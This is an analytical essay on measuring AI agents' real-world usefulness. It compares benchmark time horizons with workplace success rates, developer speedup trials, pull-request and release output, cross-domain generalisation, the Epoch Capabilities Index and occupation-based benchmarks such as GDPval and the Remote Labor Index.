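Researchers who study AI at work measure at least three outcomes. Unaided success is the share of delegated tasks that an agent completes without anyone stepping in. Time saved is the difference between how long people take to do their work with and without AI. Output is what a firm or industry produces, such as features, releases or sales. A benchmark score is closest to unaided success, but people often treat it as a forecast of time saved or output.

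An agent's success rate when working alone, the time it saves and the firm's output can each change without the others. An agent that fails every one-hour task on its own may still save 40 minutes per task by leaving drafts that a developer can finish in 20 minutes. Another may succeed at 90% of its tasks but save no time because checking its work takes too long. Time saved on programming may not raise output if releases have to wait for a security review. A firm's output can also grow because it hired more people or bought more computers, even if its agents have not improved.

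### Tasks that researchers delegate

OpenAI has published two reports on how its own researchers use agents, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on 18 November. Unlike METR's benchmark times, the human times in these reports are estimates. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would take and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It updated the method for the November report, whose main results appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

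| Estimated human time | Completed without help in March | Completed without help in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Both sets of tasks come from a single company and belong to the field that agent benchmarks cover most heavily.

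OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise since March may not be due only to better agents. Researchers may have shifted towards easier work, since OpenAI found that the amount of text agents produced while monitoring runs grew notably between January and August. But only a very large shift could explain the whole increase. Monitoring would have to grow from none of the tasks to almost two-fifths to raise the average from 25% to 46% through these two kinds of work alone.

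Success rates in real work can also understate an agent's progress when people start giving it harder tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that more people were delegating long tasks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. If an agent's success rate on a researcher's usual tasks rises from 40% to 60%, but the researcher also starts delegating an equal number of harder tasks on which it succeeds 20% of the time, its overall success rate stays at 40%. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this problem, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in messiness.

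Counting only unaided successes also misses much of what agents contribute. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a low rate of unaided success on much shorter tasks, because the intern works under human direction.

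OpenAI's researchers seem to value that kind of help highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The choice was hypothetical, and in interviews researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. This measures activity, so a day spent on a useless experiment counts as much as a day spent finding a serious bug.

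A success rate also differs from partial credit. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models scored an average of 65% on Epoch AI's own work, but a result that meets 65% of the criteria may still need a person to finish it.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of tasks that AI can complete at work. METR's older suite has too few hard tasks to measure the newest models well, so some forecasters estimate those models' time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model. They can work out how ECI scores relate to time horizons from models that have both, then apply that relationship to models that have only an ECI score.

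Naam finds that, at 80% success, horizons estimated this way are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For Google's horizon, Naam uses the model card of Gemini 4 Argon, which is Google's public description of the model. Both comparisons match the estimate to the model in use at the company. The original *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is further off, with ratios of 111 and 114.

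Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September, which is 133 times the workplace horizon at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google. The workplace horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the ratios of 33 and 41 use the same workplace horizons, the matched models have benchmark horizons of between six and seven hours.

A rough calculation suggests that an 80% horizon of 12 minutes is consistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. If we fit METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two October figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon is about 2 hours 13 minutes. Success changes slowly with task length, so the curve reaches 80% only at about 16 minutes. That figure is extrapolated well below the shortest tasks in the calculation and could easily be off by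 a factor of two.

The size of the gap therefore depends on the chosen level of reliability. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times its 80% horizons. At that ratio, a model with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours would have a 50% horizon of roughly 26 to 40 hours, or 12 to 18 times the workplace figure of 2 hours 13 minutes. That gap is still large, but it is at most about half the one Naam reports.

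Naam lists three objections to the comparison, including that the ECI may not be the best measure. The conversion from ECI scores to hours is uncertain, particularly for models beyond the range METR has measured well. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly three years of progress at METR's original rate, and the gap does not depend entirely on the conversion. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the models OpenAI used in October. That implies an 80% horizon of two to three hours, 10 to 15 times OpenAI's workplace figure. Even the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, implies a gap of four to seven times.

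Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Such a lead cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare OpenAI's and Google's models with workplace results from the same companies. It could explain part of the difference between 33 and 133 if the 26.7-hour figure is for an Anthropic model.

Anthropic has not published figures that would settle the question. Its closest measure is the share of AI research and development work that Claude led, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a task can count even if a person had to step in. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's assessment of the company as evidence of a dramatic acceleration. That assessment concerns the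 pace of progress, not the length of task an agent can finish alone.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Benchmark designers usually choose tasks that someone has already solved, as in SWE-bench, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system or to find an improvement that does not exist. If a fifth of delegated tasks of every length were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed on only 80%, and a slightly imperfect one would have no 80% horizon.

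Even if only 10% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the agents' success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39% for the two lengths, and the 80% horizon in the rough calculation would rise from 16 to 26 minutes. Impossible tasks could explain the whole gap only if they made up 56% of the four-to-eight-hour group. An agent with a true horizon of six to seven hours should complete about 80% of the possible tasks in that group, but agents completed 35% of all tasks in it. It seems unlikely that researchers delegate impossible work that often.

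OpenAI's estimates may assume a more experienced person than METR's timings do, which could explain more of the gap. METR times people new to the code, who took about 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in the small comparison by Kwa and colleagues. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, a task that takes that researcher 12 minutes might take a newcomer between one and three and a half hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. But OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, so the right correction could be much smaller.

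These corrections overlap, so we cannot simply multiply them. Naam is probably right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to the length of task one can hand an agent at work and expect it to finish. But the factor of 33 also reflects impossible requests, differences in who would do the work and the choice of 80% reliability, so it does not measure how much benchmarks exaggerate ability.

### Is the gap growing?

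Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The rough calculation supports this at 80% but not at 50%:

| Horizon fitted to OpenAI's figures | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with seven months in METR's original benchmark trend. The 80% horizon hardly moved because success rates rose proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve. Impossible tasks, or tasks for which the agent lacks essential information, could produce this pattern. As agents improve on other tasks, these make up a growing share of the remaining failures and hold down the 80% horizon.

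Which trend matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A researcher who can quickly spot and discard a bad result may be happy to delegate at a 50% success rate. Someone who asks an agent to change code that serves millions of users needs a success rate well above 80%, so the doubling of the 50% horizon helps them little. The change in the mix of delegated tasks makes both trends uncertain.

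### Time saved by developers

A randomised trial can measure time saved more directly. In 2025, METR recruited experienced open-source developers to work on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The best models of the time already had time horizons of about an hour on METR's benchmark, measured by how long the tasks would take a newcomer. The developers in the trial knew their projects, so an agent had less time to save them. The trial is good evidence about these developers and the tools of early 2025, but it is now out of date.

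METR began a follow-up trial later that year with both returning and new developers. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). However, METR (2026) considers these results an unreliable guide to the effect of current tools, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

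Some developers who did take part withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI. For example, if AI would cut one of a developer's two one-hour tasks to 54 minutes and the other to 30, the average saving would be 30%. If the developer withholds the second task, METR measures a saving of only 10%. Randomising the remaining tasks cannot correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that enter the trial.

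METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. Developers increasingly ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on a task hard to define. If a developer starts three agents and each finishes its task after an hour, each task took an hour, but the developer completed three tasks in that time. A comparison of time per task could miss this gain completely.

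METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data suggest. METR has explored other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. These transcripts are available even for people who refuse to work without AI, but using them to measure speedup requires an estimate of how long the work would have taken without it.

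METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. This is likely in part because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an extra dashboard. An agent can do such a task in a tenth of the time a person would need, but that saves no time if no one would have done it. These self-reports may be unreliable, since METR's 2025 trial showed that developers judge their own speedup poorly.

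### From faster coding to more output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer.

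Merged pull requests per engineer nearly doubled in the tenth month. Little changed when the company announced the target. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they first started using AI, and the gain grew with experience. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests had the AI-authored label.

To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after the developer started using it. They subtracted the change over the same months among other developers whose use of AI had not changed. With strict controls for changes that affected everyone in a given month, they estimate that AI raised pull requests by a factor of 1.5. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the company did not assign AI at random, and early adopters were already far more productive than other developers. Since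 the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its use, He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a public target gave them a reason to. The additional pull requests were larger than before and contained proportionally more features and bug fixes. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Developers at every level of seniority benefited by similar amounts, but the gain was concentrated in repositories created since 2022 and was barely present in older ones.

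Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the study, but He and colleagues found no clearly larger gain in output for AI users after any of these releases, even though reviewers regarded the last two as large advances in coding. The study cannot show that better models made no difference, because the logs of the company studied do not record which model each developer used, and developers adopted new models some time after their release. Still, it suggests that a jump in benchmark scores may not appear in a company's output straight away.

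Because there was more code to review, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviews soon covered more pull requests than human ones, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes. This suggests that quality did not fall sharply, although some faults take a long time to appear, and reviewers who look less closely will find fewer of them.

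Writing more code and running more experiments does not necessarily speed up research proportionally. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per active researcher in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown considerably. The company expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the upper figure, coding activity per release rose to about 2.2 times its previous level (2.8 / 1.3). Some of the extra activity may have gone into larger or better releases, which would benefit users without raising the release count. The rest may be abandoned experiments or code still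 awaiting review.

Downloads did not rise to match the increase in coding either. People have limited time to try new programs, so even a large increase in good software may attract few additional users. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value, because an update that fixes a serious fault can help all existing users without attracting new ones.

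## Whether software results carry over to other fields

Suppose a law firm reads that agent B beats agent A on a software benchmark, that B completes 60% of the tasks, and that its time horizon is twice that of last year's best agent. The firm might conclude that B is also better than A at legal work, that B can complete about 60% of legal tasks, or that agents are improving as fast in law as in software. These conclusions concern ranking, success rate and rate of improvement, and each needs its own evidence.

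AI agents' level of performance clearly differs between fields. An agent with a large lead on software benchmarks usually leads in other fields too, but a small lead often does not carry over. Agents seem to improve at similar rates on many benchmarks, although there is little evidence about work that a program cannot check.

### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, applies the time horizon to other fields. METR used public scores from nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's driver-assistance system, and ran almost no new experiments. Few of these sources included measured human times, so METR often had to improvise estimates of how long the tasks take people. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, Thomas Kwa of METR assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on his own practice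 for job interviews.

| Field | Benchmark or data | Source of human times | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR's own suite | Mostly timed professionals | About 100 minutes, doubling every 4 months or so |
| Scientific questions | GPQA Diamond | Time annotations by two experts | Similar range to software |
| Maths contests | Mock AIME | Assumed division of a three-hour exam | Similar range, doubling about every 3 months |
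| Visual computer use | OSWorld | Length of human demonstrations | About 50 times shorter, rising at a similar rate |
| Driving | Tesla user data | Distance driven at assumed speeds | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME | Length of the video | No meaningful horizon |

METR normally fits its curve to an agent's result on every task, but most public leaderboards give only an overall percentage. If a benchmark had separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR chose the horizon and slope that fitted them best. If it had only one score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own suite, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the normal method, and usually within 25%.

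The assumed slope can have a large effect on estimated horizons. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person 2 minutes and an agent completes 20% of them. The agent's horizon is about 24 seconds with a slope of 0.6 and about 5 seconds with a slope of 0.3. If a later agent completes 50%, its horizon is 2 minutes with either slope. The horizon has doubled 2.3 times with the steeper slope and 4.6 times with the flatter one, although the scores are the same. METR considers its OSWorld estimate highly uncertain because it had no way to measure the slope there.

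Despite these problems, the differences in level between fields are too large to be measurement error. Software, science questions and maths contests mostly had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes. Visual computer use, in which agents click through ordinary programs and websites, had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. OSWorld's creators found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures they sampled, often after the agent had planned the right steps. Inaccurate clicking may therefore explain much of the short horizon on OSWorld. METR doubts that it explains the equally poor results on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying text.

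Chess is an older and more extreme example. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) cites Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days. Those programs could only play chess, whereas the same model now writes code and answers legal questions, so a modern model's skills should differ less between fields. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is also speculative. Still, the example shows why a time horizon means little unless the field is named.

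The study's evidence on rates of improvement gives more support for generalising from software to other fields. Horizons for software, science and maths doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were roughly 50 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which puts them about two years behind if the doubling time is four months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the fields. METR concluded that even fields in which AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes might reach horizons of days to weeks within five years.

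Driving is the exception, because Tesla's system improved far more slowly than the language models by METR's measure. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task. If drivers take over at random once an hour on average, the 50% horizon is 60 × ln 2, or about 42 minutes. METR notes that Waymo is probably well ahead of Tesla, so Tesla's progress may not represent the field.

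Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, that the benchmarks do not independently confirm the software trend. Many of their estimates of how long tasks take people are guesses, their tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models intensively for all of the benchmarks. The guesses mainly make the time horizons less reliable, because guesses that are all too high by the same factor leave the doubling time unchanged. Training for the tests is a more serious problem for the growth rates, since it could make scores on every benchmark improve faster than performance on the work that benchmark represents.

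METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field, because tasks that are cheap to run and score are also easy to train on. It does not know whether this affects only the level of AI performance or also the rate of improvement. Its study includes very few benchmarks with short time horizons, so it cannot show whether fields where AI is weak usually catch up. The study also mostly leaves out management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

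The main disagreement is about how progress on these benchmarks relates to progress on real work. In the comments on Ho's article, a reader expected AI agents to improve more slowly on benchmarks that track economic output more closely. Kwa predicted that such benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor but that agents would improve on them at similar rates. Only if Kwa is right can a company forecast progress in its own field from the software trend and the current gap between the two.

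### What newer models have changed

The study's computer-use figures date from March 2025. According to Ho, the best agent in May 2025 scored 42.5% on OSWorld, while people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds per task. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, about half as long as Sol.

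These scores show that computer use has continued to improve, but they do not give a time horizon. The two versions of OSWorld have different tasks, and the 40 minutes is the agent's time, not a person's. METR's trend would predict a horizon of about 45 minutes in September 2026, starting from 2 minutes in March 2025 and doubling every four months. If 72.6% is the share of tasks completed and the slope is 0.6, Astra's horizon is about three times the typical human time for an OSWorld 2.0 task. The prediction would then be right if people typically need about 15 minutes for those tasks, and too high if they need much less.

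A 45-minute horizon would still be far shorter than the horizon in software. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is more than 50 times as long as 45 minutes. If the horizons in two fields grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between them stays the same, but the difference in hours keeps growing.

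### Human time as a common unit

Comparing time horizons across fields assumes that an hour of human time means roughly the same thing in each. At a minimum, a "task" must be defined the same way. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. It also does not count searching a ten-million-word text as a long task. If it did, an AI model that can find a sentence in such a text would have a horizon of weeks.

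The time a task takes humans must also predict how hard it is for AI. On the video benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about clips shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this shallow decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but that figure mostly reflects how poorly a video's length measures difficulty. Similarly, METR found no significant correlation between a task's price and the success of OpenAI's o1 on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming.

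Equal steps in human time should also correspond to roughly equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian checked this for METR's software tasks by estimating each task's difficulty from which of 26 AI models solved it. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it stays flat, as mentioned earlier.

METR's 2025 estimate of agents' time horizon for computer use was about 2 minutes, which is where this flat stretch begins. Nobody has shown whether computer-use tasks follow the same pattern, but if they do, agents' horizons there could rise fifteenfold with little improvement in ability, and the fast doubling would be weaker evidence of progress than it seems. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that software tasks longer than today's may include other flat or steep stretches.

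METR's chart may still be a good record of progress on software tasks, even where its estimates in hours are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly.

Outside software, human time can predict success so weakly that the horizon's doubling time becomes almost arbitrary. Mertens and colleagues tested models on written tasks from many occupations. On tasks that take people about 1.5 hours, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If we take the second figure as 70%, METR's slope of 0.6 implies that the horizon doubled about every 20 months, while a much flatter slope of 0.15 implies that it doubled about every 5 months. Nguyen and Fithian cite this study as a case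 in which human time predicts success poorly, so the percentages are the better measure of progress.

Judged by success rates, agents started much lower on software than models did on these written tasks, but improved much faster. GPT-4o, released in the spring of 2024, had a software horizon of roughly 6 to 9 minutes, so METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts that it would complete about 10% of 90-minute software tasks. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the prediction is 60 to 70%. The two sets of tasks are not equally demanding, because the written tasks required no tools and only minimally acceptable answers. Even so, the comparison does not support the idea that success levels and rates of improvement are the same across fields.

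### How stable the software trend is

Any forecast for another field that starts from the software trend is subject to the uncertainty in that trend. In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time would barely change, because such an error lengthens or shortens every model's horizon by the same factor.

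An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. If METR timed average programmers on one-hour tasks but exceptionally fast ones on longer tasks, a task that takes an average programmer eight hours could be counted as four. An agent that progressed from the one-hour tasks to that task would appear to have doubled its horizon twice, when it had doubled it three times. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for this.

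The choice of tasks has a larger effect. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and updated 53. The doubling time of models' time horizons fell from 165 to 131 days when measured since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days when measured since 2024. Two GPT-4 versions lost 35% and 57% of their estimated horizons, while GPT-5 gained 55%. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them.

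The new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, lies within the confidence interval of the old estimate, 165 days. But most of the tasks and models were the same in both versions, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance than the interval suggests. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The change raises the projected increase over two years from 21-fold to 48-fold. Since a revision within software can more than double a two-year forecast, switching to tasks from law or management could change it much more.

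The data also leave the shape of the trend uncertain. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's results, which matched the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best software horizon at the end of the year, but by March considered such forecasts much too conservative. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to maths puzzles solved by programming. It treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark, dependent on the human baseline and the kind of task.

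### What a single capability score contains

Researchers who want to compare models across fields can also do without human time. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) merges benchmark scores with item-response theory, the statistical method behind many school tests, which estimates how able the pupils are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. A simple version predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

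score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is a slope that shows how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

Suppose two models have capabilities of 150 and 160, and two benchmarks have difficulties of 150 and 160, both with a slope of 0.1. The models score 50% and 73% on the easier benchmark, and 27% and 50% on the harder one. The statistician starts with the scores and looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, as long as there is enough overlap between the benchmarks used for different models. Since the scale has no natural unit, a capability of 160 does not correspond to any number of hours or share of jobs.

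A single number can summarize a model's results across benchmarks because models that do well on one usually do well on others. This pattern, which statisticians attribute to a common factor, is the best evidence that rankings carry over. It suggests that a model far ahead in software will probably also be ahead in many other tested fields. But some of the pattern reflects when models were released. Models from 2026 beat those from 2024 at almost everything, partly because developers used more computing power and trained them on more kinds of work. A company choosing between current models needs to know whether smaller differences in software performance carry over too.

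Epoch AI's separate scores for maths and software show that software results may not carry over to other fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Astra scores a record 170 in maths, six points above its own software score. Epoch AI estimates that the best overall score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so six points is about five months of progress.

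Differences of two or three points are small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch AI's published 90% intervals for several leading models from 2024 and 2025 were 3 to 5 points wide. By October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166, a change as large as Astra's original lead. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a method Epoch AI has since adopted, which estimates these uncertainties better and compares models directly. Someone choosing a coding agent should in any case give more weight to the software score.

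Rankings can differ even within one kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on long office assignments overall, with stronger analysis, but that GPT-5.6 Sol still ranked first among all models for presentation. A consulting firm that sends reports straight to clients might care more about that difference than a software team would.

Even if a common factor underlies agents' scores in different fields, the scores can be much higher in one field than in another. If four agents scored 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% on software and 4%, 6%, 8% and 9% on negotiation, the correlation would be perfect, but even the best agent would fail at more than nine negotiations in ten. Correlation measures whether the agents that are better at one thing are also better at another, and it would be the same if every negotiation score were ten times higher.

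In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met Epoch AI's standard for its employees when given real tasks from the organisation. The two models had the highest ECI scores in November 2026, which showed that they were better than other models but not that they could match an employee.

An index also cannot provide evidence about fields that none of its benchmarks test. Two sets of agents could have identical scores on every coding, maths and science benchmark, even if one set negotiates well and the other badly. An index built from those benchmarks would score both sets the same. Adding ten more coding benchmarks would make the index more precise but would not distinguish the two sets. If the index included one negotiation benchmark among dozens of technical ones, it would still mostly reflect technical ability,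 and poor negotiation could appear as an unexplained deviation from the fit.

### Is the gap with open-ended work growing?

The evidence that software progress generalises mostly shows that it extends to other verifiable tasks. This evidence includes the common factor, the similar doubling times on METR's benchmarks and rapid gains in tasks unrelated to coding. For example, Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A computer can tell immediately who won a game, and answers to maths contests and multiple-choice science questions are also easy to check.

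In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks. That would be consistent with agents being easier to train on verifiable tasks. METR's update from the same month, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes several tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

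These results are good evidence of a gap, but they do not show that it is growing. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. METR's bar may be lower than what its staff would find useful. Models have improved at this open-ended task, though perhaps more slowly than at coding.

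Whether the gap is growing can also depend on how one measures it. Suppose agents succeed at 50% of verifiable tasks and 10% of open-ended ones, and each new generation multiplies the odds of success on both by four:

| Generation | Verifiable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| Second | 80% | 31% | 49 |
| Third | 94% | 64% | 30 |

The gap grows between the first two generations and shrinks between the last two, although agents improve equally fast at both kinds of task when measured by odds. Someone who saw only one of these changes could reasonably report it as the trend. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that no existing measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like degrees of temperature. Without such units, Lewis argues, we cannot say whether a model was a large or small improvement.

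Measuring how long after reaching a standard in verifiable work agents reach a comparable one in open-ended work avoids part of this problem. The gap in time is constant if that delay stays at one year, and widening if it grows to two. Measuring the delay still requires deciding which standards are comparable and testing several generations of models on the same open-ended tasks. METR's two ratings of evaluation design, a year apart, are too few for that. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

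## Benchmarks built from other occupations

Evaluators can avoid extrapolating from software tasks by testing agents on tasks from other occupations. Five benchmarks do this with work that people were, or could have been, paid for. In OpenAI's GDPval, agents produce reports, spreadsheets and other files for 44 occupations. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses finished freelance projects, and *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers 55 fields of computer-based work. GDPx covers 11 fields in which SemiAnalysis expects better models to be most valuable. The Epoch Automation Reports test agents on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff.

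| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 public, 1,320 in all | Professionals rate the work at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% (2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects | A reasonable client would accept the work in place of the freelancer's | 2.5% (October 2025), 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 152 public, 1,490 in all | The work gets full marks, mostly from a program | 24.0% (June 2026) |
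| GDPx | 206 | Full or partial marks, depending on the field | 12% (1 November 2026), 19.3% (26 November) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 | The work meets the standard for an Epoch AI employee | 65% of rubric items (October 2026) |

The papers on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out in the same month. On GDPval, the best model matched or beat professionals in nearly half of the comparisons, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed one in 40 projects. Both results can be right because the benchmarks differ in their tasks, judges and standards.

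### Where the tasks come from

OpenAI hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write GDPval's tasks, based on work they had done. They matched each task to O\*NET's list of tasks for their occupation, and each then went through an average of five human reviews. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that requires a lot of tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people.

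Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped 21 that did not suit a standardised test, then paid freelancers for samples of past work in the others. The final projects cover 23 categories and include a lot of 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video and audio. They took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5), about as long as jobs in a random sample from Upwork. But most came from freelancers who chose which finished pieces to sell, so jobs that a client cancelled or disputed are probably missing.

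Sun and colleagues tried to cover every kind of digital work. They grouped O\*NET occupations that use similar software into 55 fields and asked experts to submit projects that had taken them days or weeks. This produced 960 workflows, some with several versions. One machining workflow, for instance, has 18 workpieces. Counting every version gives 1,490 tasks, though 323 were still awaiting a final check when the paper appeared.

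Nearly all tasks in Agents' Last Exam need a result that a program can check. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" as too open, but accept a task to reproduce an existing game because a program can compare the copy with the original. This rule lets them cover far more occupations than software benchmarks do without paying human graders, but it also removes the game designer's job of deciding what the game should be.

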